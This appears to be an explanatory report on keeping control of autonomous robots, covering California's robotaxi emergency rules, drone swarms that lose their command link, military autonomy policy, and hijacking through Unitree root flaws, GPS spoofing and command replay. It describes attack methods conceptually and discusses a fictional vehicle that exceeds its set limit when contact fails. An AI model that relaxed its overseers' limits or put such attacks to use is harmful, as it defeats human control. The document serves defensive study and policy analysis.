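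The narrower duty has some merit, because a company controls how quickly it sends an order but cannot guarantee that a car surrounded by fire engines will get out within a fixed time. Firefighters, however, need an empty street, which sending an order does not ensure. A duty to tell the official which cars remained inside would help them without demanding the impossible from the company.

A directive to leave could even have made things worse in December. Cars leaving the affected area would have had to cross more dark signals, and under Waymo's old policy each crossing might have produced another request. Parking the cars and bringing them back in waves was probably safer. An early directive to avoid the area would have been more useful, because it would have kept new cars out while the queue was still short.

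### Answering the phone and moving the car

The rules also address long holds like the dispatcher's 53-minute wait. Whenever its cars are on public roads, a company must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. An official near a car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it.

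The company is legally responsible for all of these duties and must certify that it meets them. The duties cover both what its staff must do and what it must build into the car.

| Subject | What the company must do | What the car must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | Order the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | No separate deadline for leaving |
| Contact with officials | Answer calls within 30 seconds | Voice contact between nearby officials and remote staff |
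| Remote assistance | Train staff and certify them for the requests they handle | A remote stop that keeps the car still |
| Manual override | Train police and firefighters to use it | If it has an override system, control by police and firefighters in an emergency |

The words "if equipped" considerably weaken California DMV's provision on manual override, because it does not itself require every car to have an override system. It also lists only police and firefighters as users, so a paramedic would have to ask the remote staff to move a car, even though a paramedic may send a geofencing message. The state's Vehicle Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses a similar list. The company must still publish a plan that explains how first responders can turn off the automated mode, check that it is off and remove the car from the road, with or without help from remote staff.

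Remote assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV will accept a foreign licence, so assistants can work from abroad. Assistants may not move a car during a traffic stop unless an officer tells them to. Remote drivers, who steer and brake in real time, face stricter licensing rules.

The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars. A company must explain to the department how it assigns those requests and sets staffing levels, but the rules for remote assistants set no minimum number of staff and no maximum wait. During another blackout, a company could answer every dispatcher promptly while hundreds of its cars waited for advice. Dispatchers made only 31 calls during the December blackout, which a small separate team could handle far more easily than a surge of requests from the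 fleet.

The rules do require companies to monitor their driverless cars over a redundant communications network and to describe what a car will do if the connection fails or deteriorates. These provisions address the failure that outside experts first suspected in San Francisco, but a second network does not help if the same power cut disables both.

New reporting requirements should show how often cars get stuck, but they may miss many of the delays caused by an overloaded remote team. Companies must report an "immobilization" when a car stops in an active lane, cannot continue and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. They must record how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars from the same company stopped together. A car that waits six minutes for an answer and then drives away does not meet this definition. The Assembly's paper cites the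 December blackout as an example of immobilization but also notes that Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, which suggests that many of the 1,593 long stops would not have counted.

### Checking who sent a directive

A company that must act on a directive within two minutes has little time to check that it really comes from the official it names. The provisions on emergency geofencing do not prescribe a method of authentication. They let officials use ordinary means of communication, such as a telephone call, and require the company to respond to any message from an emergency response official.

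The company could instead authenticate officials before an emergency. Once an official gives notice that they want to use the system, the company has 30 business days to provide everything they need to send messages. It could use that time to issue a password or register the dispatch centre's telephone number. The rules don't make clear what the company must do if an official who has not yet registered sends a message. A fire crew from a neighbouring county might well be in that position during a large wildfire.

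Companies must separately certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". That requirement covers the cars, but a forged directive could deceive the company's staff, who would then send the fleet an authentic order. Outsiders can also stop robotaxis without hacking anything, as activists did in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the cars' hoods.

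An attacker who forged a geofencing message could clear the cars from an area, but could not send them to an address or steer them into a crowd, as someone who controlled the cars could. Ignoring a genuine message could leave cars in the way of a fire engine, which is usually worse than losing taxi service on a few streets for an hour. A company should therefore obey a plausible directive for a small area and then call the agency back to verify it. If a message closes half the city, the company should quickly check it before the two minutes run out, because the closure could strand passengers who are trying to leave.

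## Drone swarms that lose contact with their commander

Losing contact with an armed drone can be more dangerous than losing contact with a robotaxi, which can stop and will usually do nothing worse than block a street. The drone may be carrying explosives towards people, and the enemy may have jammed its link to its commander by transmitting radio noise that hides the signal.

Drones that divide tasks among themselves cope better with jamming because they need fewer messages from outside. But a commander who wants to call off an attack still has to reach them. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose a commander sends eight drones against a row of army trucks, the link fails, and villagers then take shelter beside the trucks.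 The commander may see this through another camera but have no way to call off the drones.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone that flies itself to a target chosen by a person falls outside that definition, but like an autonomous weapon, it can still carry out an outdated order after losing contact with its commander.

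### Losing the commander or losing the team

A swarm has links to its commander and links between its drones, and a jammer may break the first and spare the second. Drones that can still hear one another can pass on an order that only one of them received. Suppose each of the eight drones has a 20% chance of picking up a stop order through the jamming. The chance that all eight miss it is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

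The order therefore gets through to the swarm about 83% of the time, compared with 20% for a drone on its own. The real advantage would be smaller, because a strong jammer tends to cut off neighbouring drones together. Even so, the drones can relay the commander's order to stop over the same network they use to negotiate when they have no commander.

Mesh networks, in which every drone relays messages for the others, are hard to extend to large groups. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Economist article carried by The Straits Times, cites Ukrainian analysts who think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely for this reason.

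Drones can also coordinate by sight. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which can mark each drone's place in a queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over that target. Radio jamming cannot disrupt these visual signals, but they cannot carry a stop order. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may also act out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same.

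A rule for replacing lost drones can also undermine a recall. The chief executive of Auterion, an American company, says that if a drone running its Nemyx swarming software is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Suppose a commander learns that a drone is heading for an ambulance and recalls it. If the other drones treat it as lost, one of them will attack the ambulance instead. A recall therefore has to cancel the target for the whole team, including any drone that was out of contact when the order was sent.

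### What people decide in current swarms

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, leaves the choice of target to a person. Its drones navigate to an area on their own and orbit there, communicating with one another by radio, until they receive an instruction to strike targets that the operator has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard said Pasika had stopped massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones. His account is more useful than the company's description of Pasika as a "cheat code", but it is one user's judgement, without a count of missions or failures. The drones need a working link to receive the strike instruction at the end of the flight, when they are likely to be closest to enemy jammers.

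Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, had its first reported success in September 2025, with one operator, one scout drone and two bombers. According to The Straits Times, the operator uses the scout to find a target and the bombers attack it automatically. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack. Both accounts can be true if the bombers act automatically once the operator confirms, but the link could still fail between the confirmation and the strike.

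Fink and Westlake, who say they develop such systems, report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many of them under jamming. If that is right, the software is in wide use, but the figure is not enough to tell how many missions involved several drones at once, how many lost their link or how many hit the wrong target. Swarmer's largest reported swarm, of up to 25 drones, was used in a test.

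Outside observers have added little information so far. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones along a narrow front. Swarming software may or may not have played a part, since many drones can attack together without coordinating among themselves. A US military video released in January showed several drones hitting targets in quick succession with the help of Nemyx. The video is evidence that the software can work, but the video's makers chose what to release.

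The British Army ran a more controlled trial. In September 2026 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones for tasks such as reconnaissance. Two groups of companies supplied competing versions of the swarm. Dstl calls the experiments successful, but its announcement includes no results for jamming or lost links, or for how often an operator had to step in. Even full results would apply only partly to armed drones, because an outdated order on a reconnaissance flight would mostly waste the flight.

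The Pentagon is working on the commander's side of the problem by seeking software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a mixed fleet. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards for such software. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the organisations behind the challenge, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and promised results once the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have been running live tests of the entries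 and judging whether they lighten the operator's work.

Until the results come out, the November statement is evidence only of what the department wants, not of what the software can do. Donovan's list suits a fleet that may lose its link, because the drones can store constraints and timing before they leave. But neither official announcement explains what the vehicles should do if contact fails.

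### Return, wait, continue or abort

A drone that loses contact with its commander needs a rule, chosen before the flight, for how to act. The rule will sometimes apply to a sound order and sometimes to one that has gone wrong, and the drone may be unable to tell which.

| Response to a lost link | If the last order is still right | If the last order has become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Jamming alone defeats the mission | The attack does not happen |
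| Wait for contact | The attack is late, and batteries run down | No attack during the wait, but the next step may bring one |
| Continue within set limits | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead unless it would break a limit |
| Abort the attack | The attack fails, and troops who needed it may suffer | The attack stops, but the drone still has to come down somewhere |

Returning works for a reusable drone with enough power. A drone with 20 minutes of battery that has flown out for 12 has only eight minutes left, too little to fly the same route back. The order to return can also go out of date. If the launch team has moved and enemy troops have taken its position, the drone will fly to them, and if refugees have gathered there, it will carry explosives into a crowd. An enemy who knows the rule can turn back a whole swarm by jamming its communications.

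Waiting suits short interruptions, and Pasika's drones already orbit before an attack. But drones are exposed to enemy fire while they circle, and their batteries limit how long they can wait, so they need a second rule for when power runs low. If that rule is to return or land, a wrong order does no harm beyond a wasted flight. If it is to attack, the drones still carry out the wrong order, only later and on even older information.

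Drones that continue within set limits after losing contact can still complete the mission, but those limits determine how long a wrong order can do damage. Suppose the drones lose their link two minutes into the attack on the trucks, and the villagers arrive at minute five. If the commander's permission to strike lasts until minute ten, the drones have five minutes in which they may hit the villagers. If it lasts until minute four, it ends before the villagers arrive, but it also stops every sound attack that needs more than two minutes without contact. Auctions involve a similar choice about how long an operator's bid should stay valid after the link is lost. Robots in an auction can go back to their own scores, but a drone has no comparable score for whether an attack is still lawful.

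A limit on the drones' area would stop them if the trucks drove away into a town, but not if the villagers came to the trucks. The drones could carry software that looks for civilians, but their commander would then be relying on a machine to make a complex legal assessment. A News reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make such assessments. A cautious version could at least use the software only to cancel attacks.

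Aborting gives the best protection against a wrong attack, but it can do harm when the order was right. If soldiers are advancing because they expect the drones to destroy a machine gun, an abort may get them killed. The drone also needs a safe state, and a flying weapon has few. If it simply drops when the signal fails, it will hit whatever is below. It can instead disarm itself and land, though the enemy may then collect it, or fly to an empty patch of ground that the commander picked beforehand.

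The rule for lost contact can change during the flight. A drone could return if it loses contact on the way out, and wait if it has arrived but has no approved target. If a person has already approved the target, the drone could continue without contact for a minute or so and then abort. This limit would leave only a short time in which a wrong order could cause an attack, and a brief loss of signal would not ruin every mission. The right limit depends on how quickly the scene can change, so it may be longer for an airfield at night than for a village street.

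### Mission command

Armies faced the same difficulty long before drones, because officers often lost touch with their troops. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose applying mission command, a philosophy that goes back to the Prussian Army, to robots. The commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. When the plan stops fitting the situation, they are expected to use their initiative within the commander's intent.

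The proposal responds to the idea of "meaningful human control" in the debate on autonomous weapons. Definitions of it usually require that an operator can change a system's settings, switch it off or prevent a particular attack, and has enough time to understand what is happening. Hepworth and colleagues object that constant supervision sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful. It also depends on a permanent radio link, which the enemy can attack. They would rather commanders delegate authority before the mission and be held accountable for what they delegated.

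One example is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if the risk of detection rises above normal. It must also notify the commander and recommend what to do if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

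On a dusty stretch, the vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to its travel time. This is within its authority, so it acts and reports. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because its orders were to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is partway along the detour, and approves.

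The story shows why purpose matters. A vehicle that knew only the 5% limit might have waited at the tree while the soldier died. But this is an easy case, because the limit concerned time, exceeding it harmed nobody, and the commander agreed afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing its constraints because communication had failed. An armed drone that followed the same principle would gain freedom just when nobody could check it, and an enemy could cause this by jamming its communications.

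Suppose the eight drones have orders to stop the trucks and not to strike outside a marked area. The link fails, and the trucks leave the area. A drone that reasoned like the fictional vehicle might conclude that stopping the trucks was the real purpose and follow them into the town. Commanders would therefore have to separate the limits a drone may relax to serve the purpose, such as journey time, from those it may never relax, such as the area and the kinds of target. Someone has to write out this distinction for a drone, whereas human officers learn much of it from training and shared culture.

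Hepworth and colleagues also use the story to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. They change the answer for disciplined initiative from "yes and no" to a bounded yes. Because the mission is invented, it illustrates such initiative without showing that a real machine would exercise it well. They acknowledge that technical work is still needed to put a commander's intent into a form a machine can act on, and that mutual trust does not carry over, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander.

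### The German case for central control

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, argue in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* that a central command node should decide for the whole swarm when failure could kill people or damage vital infrastructure. A central node has information on every unit, so it can find a better overall plan than units that each choose for themselves, and it can send a new plan to all of them at once. Engineers can build it to give the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test and to investigate after an accident. Responsibility is also clearer, and the operator deals with one decision-maker instead of the combined behaviour of many.

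These are real advantages, and the last two matter especially for weapons. But the paper's own ratings do not support the abstract's claim that centralised systems with backup command nodes and mesh networks "outperform alternatives across all metrics".

| Measure | Decentralised | Hybrid | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication robustness | High | High | Medium |
| Fault tolerance | High | High | Medium |
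| Efficiency | Medium | High | High |
| Adaptability | Low | High | High |
| Predictability | Low | Medium | High |
| Human integration | Low | Low | High |

In the table, centralised control ranks last on fault tolerance and communication robustness, with a "medium" rating for each. Both ratings carry the note "with redundancy and mesh-networks", so they seem to include the improvements that the abstract relies on. The main text acknowledges that decentralised swarms do better on communication, but it contradicts the table by listing fault tolerance among the strengths of improved centralised control.

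The overall ranking also depends on how much each measure counts. If a high rating earns three points, a medium two and a low one, centralised control scores 16, hybrid control 15 and decentralised control 11. If the two measures on which centralised control comes last count double, as they might under heavy jamming, hybrid control leads with 21 points, followed by centralised control with 20 and decentralised control with 17. These totals are only a rough check, because the ratings are coarse summaries of trends in other studies and the paper reports no experiment of its own. They show, however, that the ratings favour centralised control only for someone who cares less about lost links. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich make a similar point when they describe the choice between centralised and hybrid control as a trade-off between resilience and human oversight.

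Their remedies for a single point of failure blur that choice. A backup command node helps if a missile destroys the first one, but not if the whole swarm is jammed. Against jamming, they suggest letting units make their own decisions "within broad command parameters". That is a form of hybrid control, so it should get the hybrid's lower rating for human integration.

Jamming also removes most of central control's advantage in oversight. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich distinguish real-time supervision, review after the event and limits set beforehand. They prefer real-time supervision for critical missions and think it hardly possible in a decentralised swarm. But once the link is gone, no commander can supervise in real time, however the swarm is organised. That leaves the limits set beforehand, which they accept can also work in a decentralised swarm. They also warn that people are bad at watching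 a screen passively and then suddenly intervening, so even a perfect link does not guarantee that someone stops a bad attack in time.

### The case for letting drones coordinate

Developers of coordinated drones start with the problem that flying drones separately takes many soldiers. According to The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, so eight drones could need 48. Software cannot replace the people who charge batteries and fit explosives, but it could let one operator do much of the flying.

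Fink and Westlake add that coordinated drones can carry on when satellite navigation and communications fail. Their software uses each drone's position, load and chances of survival to help choose which one should continue a mission. If the enemy shoots one down, the others can redistribute the work without waiting for a command post that may be jammed or destroyed. According to Fink and Westlake, people still make the decision to attack, because the operator approves the target and the drones settle which of them flies there and how.

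The argument for this division is strong because it leaves the drones the decisions on which they have better information. A drone can measure its own battery level and detect smoke in front of it, but it usually has less information than the commander about whether a ceasefire has begun. The division works well when a drone fails, but less well when the order is no longer valid. For example, eight drones can coordinate perfectly on which drone attacks which truck without any of them receiving the information that the trucks are no longer a lawful target.

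Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications begin to fail, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences of a mistake. They propose checking the information more strictly before launch, and they want NATO to define how accurate and recent it must be. That would prevent attacks on targets that were wrong from the start, but villagers who arrive after launch would still be in danger.

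### What US policy requires

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version, which Hepworth and colleagues still cited in 2026, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander could satisfy it by judging the target, place and time well enough before launch, an approach close to mission command. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

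The 2023 version is more specific about ending an attack. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If the link is also dead, the weapon cannot get that input and has to stop. The fictional ambulance, by contrast, asked for permission to exceed its limit, heard nothing and went ahead. However, the rule allows drones that have lost the link to continue if they can reach the trucks within the permitted time and area, even though the villagers have arrived.

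The original 2012 version also dealt with lost links directly. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which attack only targets that a person has selected, from choosing new targets if communications failed. A system like Pasika could follow that rule easily because its drones wait for an operator's targets. Software that reassigns targets among drones could follow it too, provided that every target on the list came from a person.

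The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. Safeguards against tampering and cyberattack must be in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. These safeguards matter when an attacker takes over the link instead of cutting it, since the drones then receive orders from the attacker.

### What the UN conference decided

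No treaty sets comparable rules for all countries. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November.

The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It did not decide whether people must be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation or deactivate it. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. The United States also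 did not support binding rules, while Ukraine was among the countries that backed or were open to a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because the path to a treaty remains open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. The Red Cross has reason to worry about the procedure, because if every decision needs consensus, a single country can block a rule that nearly all the others want.

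The experts can start from the elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference. Hepworth and colleagues note that the experts' discussions have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The newer wording leaves more room for judgement that a commander exercises before launch. If the experts add a requirement that weapons can be deactivated, they will also have to specify what a weapon does when the deactivation signal cannot reach it. Otherwise, a state could comply by fitting a switch that stops working under jamming.

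## When an attacker takes over the command channel

An attacker who takes over the command channel, the route by which orders reach a robot, can send their own orders, whereas jamming only blocks the commander's. Taking over the channel is one form of hijacking, which means gaining control of one or more units without authority. The more completely a robot obeys its operator, the more an attacker gains by posing as that operator.

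An attacker can take control through a route the operator does not normally use. Owners of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree use Bluetooth to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. In 2025, researchers disclosed that this setup feature could give a stranger complete control of the robot.

### The Unitree flaws

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the flaw on 20 September 2025. It affected Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 and its humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds a third humanoid, the R1.

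An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain "root" control, the highest level of permission on a computer. This would give the attacker more power than an operator normally has, including the ability to replace the software that carries out orders to walk or stop. Makris's published demonstration only restarted a robot, but he said an attacker could also plant hidden software that sends out data and blocks later updates. The owner might then be unable to install the repair.

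The robots encrypted their setup messages and checked the sender, but every unit contained the same secret keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could pass the check on all the others. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, notes that the Go2, G1, H1 and B2 share common firmware (the basic software built into a device), so one mistake exposed all four products.

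Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still call the G1's security the most mature they have observed in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the robot as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own finding about the keys. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, and the paper recommends the kind of AI defences that company develops. The paper's broad warnings should therefore be treated with more caution than the flaw itself, which has an official record.

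### From one robot to the next

Makris and Finisterre described the flaw as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within range and take them over automatically. An attacker could then capture a team without reaching its control room. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. Robots that share a warehouse are also much easier to infect this way than robots in different cities.

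Olivier Laflamme provided more direct evidence in August 2026, when he disclosed a separate set of flaws in the G1 EDU. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested automatic spread on only two, in the same room. His test supports the claim that one hijacked G1 can attack another, but gives little idea of how far an infection would spread through a working fleet.

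### A slow response, then a faster one

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the two decided to go public. They also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the force ignored them. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would soon send them to users.

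Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes the two researchers' earlier discovery of a remote-access service that Unitree had put on an older robot dog, the Go1, without telling customers. Anyone who found the service's web interface could locate the robots and watch live video from those that were online. If the owner had kept the default password, an intruder could also take full control. Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the management key for a third-party cloud service, and shut the service down. Makris could not tell whether the company had intended a backdoor or had been careless.

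Unitree handled Laflamme's report better. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree fixed a flaw in its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and that he praised its security team and earned $6,700 in rewards. When he published on 27 August, nobody had publicly confirmed a corrected firmware version, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026). A new version released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it himself.

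Many robot flaws have no confirmed fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a database, launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific records have evidence of a fix.

### False positions instead of false orders

An attacker can also move a robot without sending it an order. A hovering drone constantly compares its estimated position with the one its operator told it to hold, and flies back if the two differ. If a false navigation signal makes it calculate that it is rising, it descends, even though it is still responding to its operator's genuine order to hover.

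In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used counterfeit GPS signals to take over a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how they sent the signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away while the drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground. Once its receiver accepted the false signals, the drone moved to correct an error that did not exist. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a takeover was possible.

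The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height given by GPS. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate how its height was changing, so a false speed was enough to force the drone down. Extra sensors help only if the software compares their readings and rejects any that do not fit.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, count a drone as captured when the attacker can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its position and speed. They also consider covert attacks, in which the attacker tries to keep the GPS receiver and the drone's other sensors from detecting the deception. Such an attack could take a drone far from its planned route without raising an alarm.

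Capturing a drone with false GPS signals gives the attacker less precise control than stealing its command channel. An attacker who sends false commands can let the robot's own software do the steering, but one who sends false positions has to track where the drone really is and predict how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues thought it was easy to make a drone crash this way but hard to control it finely. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues later examined how hard it is to control a drone through false GPS signals alone without crashing it, in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*.

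The navigation signal needs its own authentication, because false signals arrive through a different receiver from the operators' commands and authenticating those commands does not stop them. Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered civilian users such a check since July 2025, and receiver makers are now building it into products, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The European Commission (2025) stated that no other satellite navigation system then offered civilians open authentication.

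Even a genuine signal can mislead a receiver if it arrives late. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. An attacker who records authentic signals and rebroadcasts them a millionth of a second late adds about 300 metres to the measured distance, the distance the signal travels in that time. Shepard and colleagues warned in 2012 that even the best defences were not foolproof.

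### The drone that landed in Iran

The Texas test followed a more famous but unconfirmed case. In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170, an American stealth drone, largely intact. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it fly home on autopilot. He said they had then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of Afghanistan.

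If that is true, the specialists used the drone's lost-link rule to capture it, since the drone can return to its base only if it can locate it.

US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* doubted that Iran could have detected a stealth aircraft, jammed its encrypted navigation signals and replaced them with convincing false ones. Most thought a mechanical or other failure was more likely. The damage to the drone's underside fits both accounts. The engineer attributed it to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the real base and the landing site, while sceptics attributed it to a rough landing after a failure.

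The 2012 test does not settle the dispute either, because the Texas drone used unencrypted civilian signals. Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims "highly questionable". They mentioned a conjecture that the RQ-170 switched to civilian signals when its military ones were jammed, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Checking the sender and the time

The basic defence against false commands is authentication, or checking that a command comes from its stated sender. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the command, and the robot checks the code before it obeys. If an attacker changes the command, the code no longer matches.

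In the simplest version, the robot and the operator share a key, so a thief who takes a robot apart may learn how to forge orders. Digital signatures avoid this with two keys. The operator keeps a private key that creates signatures, and the robot stores a public key that can only check them, so taking the robot apart reveals nothing an attacker could use to sign a command.

Authentication still fails if someone steals the private key or tricks the operator into signing a bad order. For example, a caller could trick the operator by faking one of California's robotaxi directives. Authentication also fails if an attacker can bypass it, as an intruder with root control can by deleting the signature check.

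A genuine command can also be dangerous at the wrong time. Suppose an operator orders a robot to cross an empty loading bay. An attacker records the signed message and replays it an hour later, when people are working there. Numbering the commands prevents this. If the robot has already carried out command 57, it rejects any later copy with the same number.

Numbering commands does not stop an attacker from delaying one. If the attacker blocks command 58 and delivers it an hour later, its number is still new to the robot. Commands also need an expiry time, as the operator's bids in an auction do. But if the robot sets its clock from navigation satellites, false signals could make an expired command look current.

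The robot could instead send the operator a fresh random number and accept only a command that includes it. This proves that the operator signed the command after the robot's request, without relying on a clock. But it needs a working link in both directions, so a drone that can receive commands but cannot transmit would have to ignore a genuine order to stop.

### Separate keys and limits on commands

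Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from a single theft. If 100 robots share one key, a thief who extracts it from one can command all 100. With separate keys, the thief can command only that robot, and the owner can cancel its key without disturbing the other 99.

However, somebody has to issue and store those keys. In Laflamme's case, a G1 required a secret key for part of its setup, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to any account without checking who owned the robot. Unitree has since fixed the flaw.

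Robots with separate keys also need separate permissions. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark's robot vacuums each had their own digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity. The separate identities worked as intended, but Shark's servers didn't limit what each one could do, so an attacker could use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found the flaw took control of a second vacuum he had bought for the test. Shark fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026.

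Robots can also reject dangerous commands regardless of who sends them. A hospital's delivery robot could cap its speed at a slow walk, so that a hijacker could not make it race down a corridor. The cap must be stored where the hijacker cannot change it. On the G1, according to Хакер, root access to one computer gives control of the motors as well as the camera and speaker. An attacker with that access could remove a speed limit set in that computer's software. The limit would be safer in a separate motor controller that accepts no changes by radio.

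Such limits cannot prevent every harmful use of a permitted command. Designers usually want a robot to accept a stop command at any time, which makes a false stop an easy form of sabotage. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in, and another flaw let an attacker lock out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency had reported no solution. A false stop wastes time in an empty field, but on a road it could leave the robot in the path of a truck.

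### How many people should approve an override

A fleet's owner could require several people to approve a powerful command, each with their own key. An attacker would then need to steal more keys to forge a command, but a real override would also be harder because more people would have to be available.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a thief steals any given key and a 90% chance that any given holder is reachable when needed. Suppose also that these events are independent, so that one theft does not make another more likely. If three people hold keys and any two can approve, the chance that a thief obtains enough keys is

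3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The first part covers the three ways to steal exactly two keys, and the second covers the theft of all three. The same method gives the chance that at least two holders are reachable:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

| Approval needed | Thief can forge a command | Owner can send a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 90% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
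| All three | 0.0125% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three keys makes forgery less likely than a single key does, and makes it more likely that the owner can send a real override. Requiring all three makes forgery far less likely still, but more than a quarter of the time the owner would be unable to send a real override. Requiring all three might be acceptable for replacing the fleet's software, which can usually wait, but it would be a poor rule for stopping a robot that is about to hit someone.

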